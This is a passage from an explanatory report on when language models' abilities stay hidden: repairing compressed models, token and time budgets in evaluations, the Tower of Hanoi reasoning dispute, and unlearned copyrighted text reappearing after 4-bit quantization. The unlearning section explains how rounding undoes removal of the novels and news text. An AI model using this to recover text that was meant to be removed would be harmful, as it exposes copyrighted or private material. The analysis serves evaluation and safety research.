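The experimenters matched each possibility with a type of repair. LoRA trains small matrices and adds their output to that of the model's own matrices. They treated it as a way to put back lost knowledge. They treated trained prompts as a way to redirect the model to knowledge it still had. They reasoned that if prompts repaired a model as well as LoRA did, the knowledge had only been displaced.

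They compressed Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B, either by quantizing the weights to 3 bits with GPTQ or by removing half of them with SparseGPT. Every repair used about 41 million tokens of general text from the same collection used for calibration. They tested the models on nine tasks covering factual knowledge, common sense and language.

They also tried a method that chooses between two trained prompts, one 50 vectors long and the other 100. It uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. The method keeps the prompt that receives more attention from the question's tokens and hides the other.

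| Average accuracy on nine tasks (%) | Llama, 3-bit | OPT, 3-bit | Llama, half pruned | OPT, half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 57.55 | 51.47 | 57.23 | 51.74 |
| Best LoRA | 58.06 | 52.16 | 57.63 | 51.79 |
| Best single prompt | 58.42 | 51.98 | 57.50 | 52.18 |
| Choice of two prompts | 58.79 | 52.17 | 57.53 | 52.18 |

All the gains are small. The largest is 1.24 points, for the 3-bit Llama model with a choice of prompts, and no repair added more than 0.44 points after pruning. The tables use the compressed models' scores as the baseline, so they show how much accuracy each repair added but not what share of the loss it recovered. In Xu and colleagues' study, repair recovered 25% and 50% of the loss in a 3-bit LLaMA-7B, which suggests that much of the loss may have remained here too, although the two studies used different tests.

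The best evidence for displacement comes from factual questions. On TriviaQA, the 3-bit Llama model improved from 33.0% to 36.4% with a choice of prompts and to 34.9% with the best LoRA. The 41 million tokens of general web text used for repair are very little compared with a model's original training, and they are unlikely to contain many of the answers. A single prompt with about 0.1 million trainable numbers also raised the model's average to 58.13%, slightly above the best result for LoRA, which used 4.4 to 8.9 million. A prompt that small is unlikely to have taught the model many new facts, so some of the answers were probably still in the compressed weights.

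This doesn't show that most of the missing knowledge was displaced. LoRA's small gains don't rule out forgetting, because LoRA was trained on the same general text as the prompts were. If a model had truly forgotten who wrote a certain novel, and the text never mentioned it, LoRA couldn't have restored the fact. A proper test of relearning would have included the forgotten facts in the training text and measured how quickly the model learned them, compared with facts it had never known.

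The two repairs also don't correspond neatly to relearning and redirecting. LoRA changes how a model processes its input, so it can redirect the model as well as teach it. A prompt can also store information. One hundred vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold about 6.5 million bits, enough for many thousands of short answers. The prompt is unlikely to have stored answers to test questions because it was trained on general text, but LoRA was trained on the same text, so the same reasoning applies to it.

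The pruned Llama results partly contradict the argument for displacement. LoRA raised the model's TriviaQA score from 28.9% to as much as 33.3%, while choosing among prompts raised it only to 30.4%. By the paper's reasoning, that would suggest that pruning had erased some facts. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, every repair made pruned Llama worse. Its score fell from 74.5% to between 70% and 72% with LoRA or trained prompts, so the training damaged at least one ability that had survived pruning.

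The experimenters found further support for displacement in the models' internal activity. Trained prompts changed the pattern of attention much more than LoRA did, and the experimenters took this as a sign that the prompts were redirecting the model. But a model has a fixed total of attention to share among the earlier tokens, so any extra vectors that receive some of it change the pattern, whether or not they help the model find a fact. Testing untrained prompts of the same length would show how much of the change comes from adding vectors alone.

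The study also reports no test of the trained prompts on the intact models. Since a trained prompt greatly improved the intact model's perplexity in Xu and colleagues' experiment, some of the 1.24-point gain may be a general benefit. Perplexity and accuracy also don't always improve together. For the 3-bit Llama model, longer prompts kept improving perplexity but not always accuracy.

The paper concludes that its experiments "strongly endorse" displacement. The abstract of a workshop version, *Simple LLM Compression Recovery Using Dynamic Prompting with Theoretical Analysis* (Hoang, Cho and colleagues, 2024), makes a narrower claim. It keeps the distinction between forgotten and displaced knowledge, but reports only that prompting has a competitive advantage over methods such as LoRA. The evidence fits this claim better. Prompts recovered a little of what the models had lost, and some of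 that was probably displaced knowledge, but the experiments don't show what happened to the rest.

### Why pruning again is not a repair

In UniComp, von Rad and colleagues got a much larger recovery by replacing the usual calibration text for pruning with problems from MATH, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 55% on GSM8K after SparseGPT removed half its weights, compared with 36.9% when the calibration data were web text. The intact model scored 76.8%, so the new calibration data avoided about 45% of the loss.

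Von Rad and colleagues pruned the intact model again rather than repairing the model with 36.9%. This time they removed a different set of weights and adjusted the remaining ones to suit the new problems. The second pruned model may have kept some weights that matter for mathematics and that the first had lost, so this result doesn't show that the first had kept a hidden ability to do mathematics.

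The result shows that removing half the weights need not damage mathematical ability as much as it did when the calibration set was web text. An evaluator measuring what a given level of pruning destroys should therefore try more than one calibration set. To learn what the model that scored 36.9% still knew, the evaluator would have to keep the pruned weights at zero and try to restore the score with training that contains no mathematics. Giving the intact model the same training would show how much of any gain was recovery rather than new learning.

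## Models that are given too little compute to answer

A model with intact weights can still fail a test because it is given too little compute. This should be the easiest weakness to diagnose, since testers can raise the limit and rerun the test without changing the model. Diagnosis can still be difficult because large compute budgets are expensive, a test may impose several limits at once, and a model given more compute may keep failing for another reason.

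### Running out of room to write

A model that reaches its token limit stops in the middle of a sentence or a calculation, so the marking software finds no final answer and records a failure. The tester can distinguish this from inability by checking how each run ended. If many runs stopped at the limit, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. If the model finished early with a wrong answer, a higher limit alone would probably not have helped.

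This check can mislead when the correct answer is very long. A model may shorten its answer to save space and so never reach the limit, or it may make an early mistake that spoils the rest. Both possibilities came up in a dispute that began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

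The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the four. It starts with n disks stacked by size on the first of three pegs, and the player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move the other n − 1 disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore doubles in length, plus one move, with each extra disk, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks.

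Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and was close to zero on larger puzzles. Near the point where accuracy fell, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

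Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the answers were too long to write out. He credits this comment mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. He estimated 10 tokens per move, which gives the following lengths for the list of moves alone.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
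| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 15 disks, the list would need five times the budget, so a model's failure to write it isn't evidence about its reasoning. But the models' performance collapsed at around eight disks, where the list uses only 4% of the budget. Lawsen concedes this but argues that the models stopped early because they expected the answer to be too long. In someone else's replication, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

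A model that stops early to save space should leave a list of moves that is correct up to where it stops. In a reply added to their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the lists contained errors long before the end. The first invalid move typically came at around move 40 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 moves with ten. Early stopping can't explain these errors. The researchers dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, which answers the objection about length.

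Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran few trials. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program. Even so, his result fits Apple's finding that the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt included the solution method. Both results suggest that the models had more trouble carrying out the method over many moves than finding it.

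Lawsen also objected that a second puzzle, River Crossing, was impossible at some of the sizes tested, and this was plainly right. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted the models' answers at those sizes as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes. They reply that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

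In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and two seats, so Apple's result at that size does not hold for all reasoning models. The length of a solution is also a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty. Gemini solved it with 100 pairs and four seats, which takes up to 200 moves, but did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work.

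Asking Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time reduced the output at each stage, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks upward and often moved them back and forth without breaking any rule.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a software tool that reported the new position. Both models failed on smaller puzzles this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often went in loops. The study used single runs, so the exact size at which each model failed may be partly due to chance. None of the solutions written at once reached the 30,000-token limit, so the output limit doesn't explain why these models failed with eight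 disks, although it was a real flaw in the largest puzzles.

### Small errors over many steps

Small errors can build up over a long answer in an intact model as well as a compressed one. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T moves right with probability pᵀ. To solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks (255 moves) half the time, it must get 99.7% of its moves right. With ten disks (1,023 moves), it must get 99.93% right.

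*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying only how many moves the model had to list. The disks were labelled in random order so that the model could not copy a memorised solution. The model was also given a rule for choosing which disk to move at move n, based on the position of the rightmost 1 in the binary form of n. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell roughly as predicted by a formula for accumulating random errors. The study takes this as evidence that the mistakes were not caused by a failure of reasoning.

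Shojaee and colleagues had argued that random sampling was not the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when they removed the randomness, and it did better with sampling, at 18.2%. But removing the randomness doesn't remove the errors, because a model can rank a wrong move first. Claude's results are harder for the theory to explain. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, whereas with a constant error rate, the number of disks should not affect when the first error comes. Perhaps each move is harder when the model has more disks to keep track of.

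If slips are the problem, extra computation can correct them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gives each move to a separate call of the model, discards replies that show signs of trouble, and keeps drawing answers until one leads the others by k votes. If the model picks the right move with probability p and all its errors fall on the same wrong move, the right one wins the vote with probability

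1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, a model that answers once per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of completing all the moves to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. These figures assume that errors in repeated answers are independent, which won't be true if the model always gets a particular position wrong.

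The model can therefore choose single moves reliably enough for the task, given many attempts at each. But the researchers divided up the task and built the voting system, so the result doesn't show that the model could organise a million moves by itself. The ability is hidden in the sense that it appears when a procedure structures the work for the model without supplying any of the moves.

### Answering without written reasoning

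Some tests require a model to answer immediately. When a model fails under this limit, its wrong answer is still complete and fluent, so it doesn't look cut off. The obvious way to check whether the limit caused the failure is to let the model write out its working. If the score rises, the gain could come from the extra computation or from the content of the working.

Filler tokens help to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that lacks the compute to use it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made models answer competition mathematics problems immediately, but put meaningless text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" between the question and the answer. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51%, a difference that chance would produce about four times in ten million. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. When Greenblatt told the model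 to expect filler but included none, accuracy was about 46%, so the improvement depended on the tokens themselves.

Filler works because a model computes a hidden state at every token it reads, and the final answer can use all of them. More tokens therefore allow more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations, since each token passes through the same fixed number of layers and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In the salt question, a model might work out the molar mass and convert the volume in parallel, but it has to multiply afterwards. Written reasoning removes this restriction because the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer.

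Counting from 1 to 300 contains no information about a mathematics problem, so the six-point gain is a clean example of elicitation. The gain is modest, though, and earlier research found none in models released before 2024. A tester who tries filler on an older model and sees no change has learned little about what the model could do with written reasoning.

A fair comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones also requires equal token budgets. Shojaee and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens, so the ordinary model could make more attempts while the reasoning model produced longer reasoning. On MATH-500, the ordinary models reached about the same pass@k, so much of the reasoning models' lead on that test came from using more tokens per attempt. The reasoning models still did better on AIME, a harder competition, and clearly better on medium-sized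 puzzles.

Forcing a model to reason for longer doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story know and believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two test sets, ToMBench and ToMATO, and the study links the harm from long reasoning to more complex questions. On the easiest of Apple's puzzles, models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. If a model's score stays flat as its reasoning gets longer, that is evidence that it isn't short of reasoning tokens, but it may still lack something else, such as a tool.

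### What larger budgets change

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied several of these limits together. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual on five tests. The token budget covers everything a model reads and writes, so an agent that rereads its own history at every step uses it up quickly. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five times without. A run ended when the model learned that it had succeeded, when a second model judged that three answers in a row were the same, or when the budget ran out.

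The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that testers commonly use. The last column gives the share of unsuccessful runs that used up their tokens, counting only runs with feedback.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Failures that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 8% |
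| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Under 1% |

The gains on TerminalBench and HealthBench are small, but for different reasons. On TerminalBench, the budget was only slightly larger than usual, and more than a third of the failures still ran out of tokens. The models might well have solved more with 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold, and almost every run ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More of the same kind of compute would probably not help there, though different tools or instructions might.

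The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. Two older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with more compute. Testing models with too little compute can therefore hide progress between generations as well as ability in a single model.

Part of the gain comes from extra attempts. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers after the first added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. Feedback adds information that lets a model rule out wrong guesses, so the 9.3 points are better evidence of the model's existing knowledge, although even that figure includes right answers that the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted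 only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

Limiting the number of attempts can also make a model seem to need longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones on the same total token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 41.7% to 60.6% with ten runs. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and ten runs did better only when the total approached 10 million tokens, because with smaller budgets each run was too short to make progress.

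Extra attempts eventually stop helping. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times and concluded that another 100 attempts would not reveal many more problems it could solve. The newer models in AISI's study also tended to gain less from splitting the budget across attempts, because they made better use of a single long run.

### Long tasks and open problems

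A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. About 8% of the institute's short hacking exercises required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

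AISI also estimates a time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. In an earlier analysis, AISI gave 12 hours as the length of the longest task in its suite, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

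The same article reports that a larger budget raised software engineering scores by about 25%, far more than the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table. The gains differ because the article starts from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from 7.3 and 16 million, after most of the gain has already happened.

Budgets matter even more when nobody knows whether a task is possible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem. According to Epoch AI (2026), each model also had one attempt and 72 hours of working time per problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, solved two of the problems (3%).

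A lucky guess won't pass a proof checker, and the tested models couldn't have learned the solutions in training because their training data ended before anyone had published them. The two successes are therefore strong evidence of ability. The 66 failures are only weak evidence of inability, because more attempts might have solved some of those problems. Suppose the model had a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems and no chance on the rest. One attempt at each problem would solve two on average, and five attempts at each would solve about seven. But five attempts at all 68 problems could cost up to $102,000, compared with $20,400 for one attempt at each.

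### Losing track of earlier work

A model working on a long task can also run short of context memory, the text and internal state it can still use from earlier steps. It may then repeat experiments, rediscover rules or return to a plan it has already rejected. This can look like poor reasoning, and a larger token budget may only give the model more time to repeat earlier work. A better test keeps the token budget fixed and changes what the model can remember.

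ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores under two harnesses (the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

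The model scored higher with the adapter than in the Standard harness, even though the adapter run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the games that the model solved under both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects a change in memory, since total compute fell as the score rose.

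OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning and compact its history. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, and it changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. But neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the low scores under the official harness were poor evidence that the model couldn't play them.

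### Missing tools and the clock

A model without a tool it needs often describes the right method and then makes a mistake carrying it out. Giving it a calculator or letting it run code will show whether that mistake was the only problem. But the tool may also do the part of the work the test was meant to measure. Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow tools for this reason, comparing the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration.

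Their rule suits a study of whether a model can follow a long procedure by itself, but it would be a poor fit for a safety test, because anyone who misuses a model can let it run code. Tools also differ in how much of the work they do for the model. A program could generate the whole list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi. The tool that Su and colleagues provided only carried out each move and reported the new position, and the models did no better with it than without it.

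Time limits can also make results depend on the hardware. A model can write less in an hour on a slow server, so the same weights can fail there and pass on a fast one. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single reply exceeded 90 minutes, so slow replies did not count as failures.

A time limit can make a compressed model look better than the original. The pruned LLaMA model that von Rad and colleagues measured generated text about 1.7 times as fast as the intact model, so it might finish problems within the limit that the intact model would not. Giving both models the same number of tokens would show whether pruning improved anything besides speed.

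### Short budgets and weaker models

Quantization can change how much a reasoning model writes as well as how often it is right. Suppose a full-precision model needs about 10,000 tokens to solve a hard problem, while its 4-bit copy makes and corrects more errors, so it needs 13,000 to reach the same answer. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the copy fails, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that it has lost the ability to solve the problem. With a limit of 20,000, both models would solve it.

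The tester can separate these effects by running both models at several token limits and recording how many answers each one finishes. Accuracy among finished answers can make the model that finishes fewer look more accurate than it is, because a model tends to finish easier problems first. The tester therefore has to raise the limit until both models finish nearly every answer.

A higher limit doesn't always help a damaged model that runs out of space. The pruned Qwen model that wrote "your and your and your" could reach any limit without getting closer to an answer. Reading a few unfinished replies will usually show whether the model was still making progress. Quantization could also make a model stop too soon, in which case raising the limit wouldn't help and the tester would have to prompt it to continue.

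A model that has had too little training compute is different because its weights may never have contained the full ability. A coarse test can make such a model's abilities seem to appear suddenly as training continues. For example, a half-trained model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 100 questions and one attempt at each would give it a score of zero about 91% of the time. If further training raises the success rate per step to 80%, the expected score rises to about 11%, and at 95% it reaches about 60%.

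Scoring each step separately would show steady progress throughout training. The half-trained model had a partial ability at each step, which further training improved, so it would be misleading to say that it had a hidden ability to do the whole task. Hu and Frank's finding that abilities appear earlier in training under easier formats should be interpreted with the same care, since an easier format may require only part of the ability.

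### Whose budget counts?

An ability that appears only after 50 million tokens stays hidden in a test that allows 2.5 million. Whether that matters depends on who might pay for the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at large token budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets show what is available to almost anyone. A government assessing a hostile state's ability to attack a power grid should look at the large-budget results, and a company choosing a model for its help desk should look at the small-budget ones.

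Blind search is the baseline here, as guessing is in a test that allows many attempts. If a model succeeds with a large budget, that is evidence of its ability only if blind search would do worse with the same budget. For example, a program that tries every legal move would solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks after visiting at most 3⁸, or 6,561, positions. The Erdős proofs are clear evidence of ability, because nobody could find them by generating random lines of Lean for $300. But blind search might do as well as a model that reaches a short numerical answer after hundreds of attempts, with a marker rejecting each wrong one.

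The relevant budget also changes over time. If the price per token falls by a factor of ten, a $300 attempt costs $30, and more people can afford to use an ability that the weights had all along. An evaluation of a model anyone can download may therefore soon be out of date if it stops at today's ordinary budget, even if nobody trains the model further.

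## When compression brings out what the full model did not show

Compressing a model sometimes brings out an ability that the full-precision version did not show. Compression also changes some answers at random, which turns a few wrong answers right on any long test, so a convincing example needs a large gain and a reason to expect it. The best examples come from unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers use it when a model has learned copyrighted or private text and training a new one without that text would cost too much. In several experiments, a model stopped reproducing the unwanted text after unlearning, then started again once researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits.

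### Novels that came back at 4 bits

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on MUSE, a benchmark with two sets of text to forget, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. MUSE's developers started from language models that had not been trained on these texts. They trained one copy on both the text to forget and related text to keep, such as pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. This copy is the original model that each unlearning method modifies. They trained another copy only on the text to keep. This retrained model shows how a model behaves if it has never been trained on the text to forget.

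Three of the six methods use gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make it less probable. Used alone, it soon ruins the whole model, so developers usually add a constraint. One version minimises

E_forget[log p(x)] + α · E_keep[KL(p, p₀)]

where p stands for the model's probabilities and p₀ for the original's. The first term falls as the text to forget becomes less probable. The second uses KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, to penalise the model for departing from the original on the text to keep. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The other three methods use negative preference optimization (NPO), which also makes the text less probable but changes the model more gradually.

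The next table shows results for gradient ascent with the KL constraint on the Harry Potter novels. The first test gives the model the start of a passage to continue. ROUGE-L scores the continuation from 0 to 100, based on how many words it shares with the real text in the same order. The other two columns give ROUGE-L scores for the model's answers to questions.

| Model | Bits per weight | Continuing the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the fan wiki |
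|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original | 4 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 16 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned | 8 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned | 4 | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 16 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 4 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |

At full precision, the unlearned model continued the novels no better than the model that had never read them. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, but at 4 bits its score rose to 75.6. (Where Zhang and colleagues test a remedy, they give the full-precision score as 23.8 instead of 13.0. The recovery is large either way.)

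The retrained model is the control. If rounding made models better at continuing prose, its score should have risen too, but it fell slightly, from 14.3 to 13.6. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so the unlearned model's weights must still have contained much of the text.

The unlearned model scored 15.1 on questions about the novels, well below the 28.9 of the retrained model, which had never read them, so unlearning had also damaged its ability to answer questions in general. Rounding to 4 bits raised its score by 19.5 points, but the first 9 only brought it level with the retrained model at 4 bits. Its score on the fan wiki also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3, although the same rounding lowered the original model's score to 50.5. On all three tests, the unlearned model performed much like the original when both were at 4 bits.

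Zhang and colleagues describe this case as a recovery from 13% of the original knowledge to about 89%. The two percentages seem to use different baselines. The 13% matches 13.0 divided by the original model's 99.8 at full precision, while the 89% matches 75.6 divided by the original model's 85.3 at 4 bits. Measured against the full-precision original, the second percentage would be 76%.

The same complication affects the paper's headline result. Across the four methods with a constraint, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Averaging the published scores for continuing text and answering questions gives similar figures, 23% and 86%, if each model is compared with an original at the same precision. If both are compared with the full-precision original, the 4-bit figure falls to 62%. The 86% figure is a better measure of how far rounding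 undid the unlearning, while the 62% figure is a better measure of how much of the text a user could get back.

Better rounding methods did not prevent the recovery. On the news articles, the model unlearned with the same method scored 33.8 under plain 4-bit rounding, 33.7 under AWQ and 33.2 under GPTQ. AWQ and GPTQ are calibrated on general text, so their calibration does not specifically preserve an edit that concerns particular articles.

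### Why small edits disappear

Unlearning with a constraint changes the weights very little. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step is controlled by this setting) of 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the peak rate in the original training of Llama-3-8B. The original and unlearned weights are therefore so close that coarse rounding often gives them the same value.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. The rounding formula gives steps of 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 = 1.5625 at 8 bits. If unlearning raises one weight from 30 to 30.5, the edit disappears at 4 bits, because every weight from 12.5 up to 37.5 rounds to 25. It survives at 8 bits, because 30 rounds to 29.6875 and 30.5 rounds to 31.25.

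The paper says that a change must exceed 12.5 to show up at 4 bits, but a much smaller one can do so if the weight starts near a boundary. Raising a weight from 37.4 to 37.9 moves its rounded value from 25 to 50. If weights are spread evenly within the steps, an increase of 0.5 crosses a boundary only when the weight starts in the last 0.5 of its interval, so

chance of crossing = size of the change / size of the step

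for any change smaller than one step. That gives 0.5/25 = 2% at 4 bits and 0.5/1.5625 = 32% at 8 bits. Coarse rounding therefore erases 98% of these edits, while finer rounding erases 68%.

The edits that survive also become larger, because a weight that crosses a boundary moves by a whole step. At 4 bits, 2% of the weights move by 25, and at 8 bits, 32% move by 1.5625. The average movement is 0.5 in both cases, the same as before rounding, but individual movements vary much more at 4 bits. Their standard deviation is 3.5, seven times the intended edit, compared with about 0.73 at 8 bits. This makes 4-bit rounding more likely to undo unlearning, but it won't necessarily do so, because some of these errors could cancel out when a layer adds up its inputs.

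*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how unlearning changed the weights of a real model, Llama-2-7B. The researchers made the model unlearn the news articles by combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on the text it was meant to keep. The average weight moved by 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. They then rounded the weights of the original and unlearned models and counted how many weights had the same value in both.

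| Bits per weight | Step size | Weights that round to the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0000653 | 87.19% |
| 8 | 0.0167 | 99.19% |
| 4 | 0.268 | 100.00% |

These figures support the idea that rounding hides most edits, but the number of unchanged weights is not enough to predict whether the forgetting survives. At 8 bits, fewer than 1% of the weights differ, yet the forgetting stayed almost intact at that precision in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A small share of the weights must be able to produce most of the forgetting.

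The 4-bit figure is also less informative than it looks, because it uses one step size for the whole model. Most weights in a model like this are only a few hundredths in size, so steps of 0.268 would round nearly all of them to the same one or two values, making the model useless. Practical 4-bit methods use a separate, smaller step for each group of weights. Mishra and Mehreen still found an overlap of 99.94% with a separate step for each matrix, but this is also coarser than the rounding normally used.

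Making the edits larger tests the explanation more directly. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model most involved in predicting the text to forget. The model from the table then scored 16.6 on continuing the novels at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits, so the recovery disappeared. They also changed the strength of the constraint, so the size of the edits may not be the only cause. In a model unlearned with a different constraint, the larger edits also lowered the score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2.

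After gradient ascent without a constraint, the model scored zero on continuing the novels at every precision, but it also scored zero on questions about the fan wiki, so it had lost its general abilities along with the novels. The edits were probably large enough to survive rounding because nothing kept the weights near their original values.

However, a model that scores zero at full precision may still have kept much of what it needs to answer the questions. Unconstrained NPO also reduced all three scores to zero at full precision, but at 4 bits the model regained 7.0 points on continuing the novels and 17.8 on the fan wiki questions. The recovery was larger with RMU, a method that pushes the model's hidden states for the unwanted text towards random values. At 4 bits, the RMU model's scores rose from zero to 29.3 on the questions about the novels and 41.8 on the fan wiki questions, and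 from 14.2 to 50.5 on continuing the novels.

### Do other experiments find the same recovery?

Several later experiments on MUSE agree with Zhang and colleagues. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) repeated the comparison with Llama-2-7B and found that 4-bit rounding weakened most of the unlearning methods, with unconstrained gradient ascent again the exception. Results at 8 bits stayed closer to those at full precision. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the control and found that rounding the retrained models to 4 bits changed their scores for continuing the unwanted text by only −0.20 on the news articles and −0.45 on the novels.

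Mishra and Mehreen found that their model's score for continuing the news articles rose from 0.0 to 24.4 at 4 bits, close to the rise from 0.0 to 25.0 that Zhang and colleagues had reported for the same method. Both rises overstate the recovery, because the retrained model scores 18.5 at 4 bits without having been trained on the articles. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the quantized original model, which was trained on the articles, scored 34.2, so the unlearned model regained about 40% of the gap between the retrained and original models.

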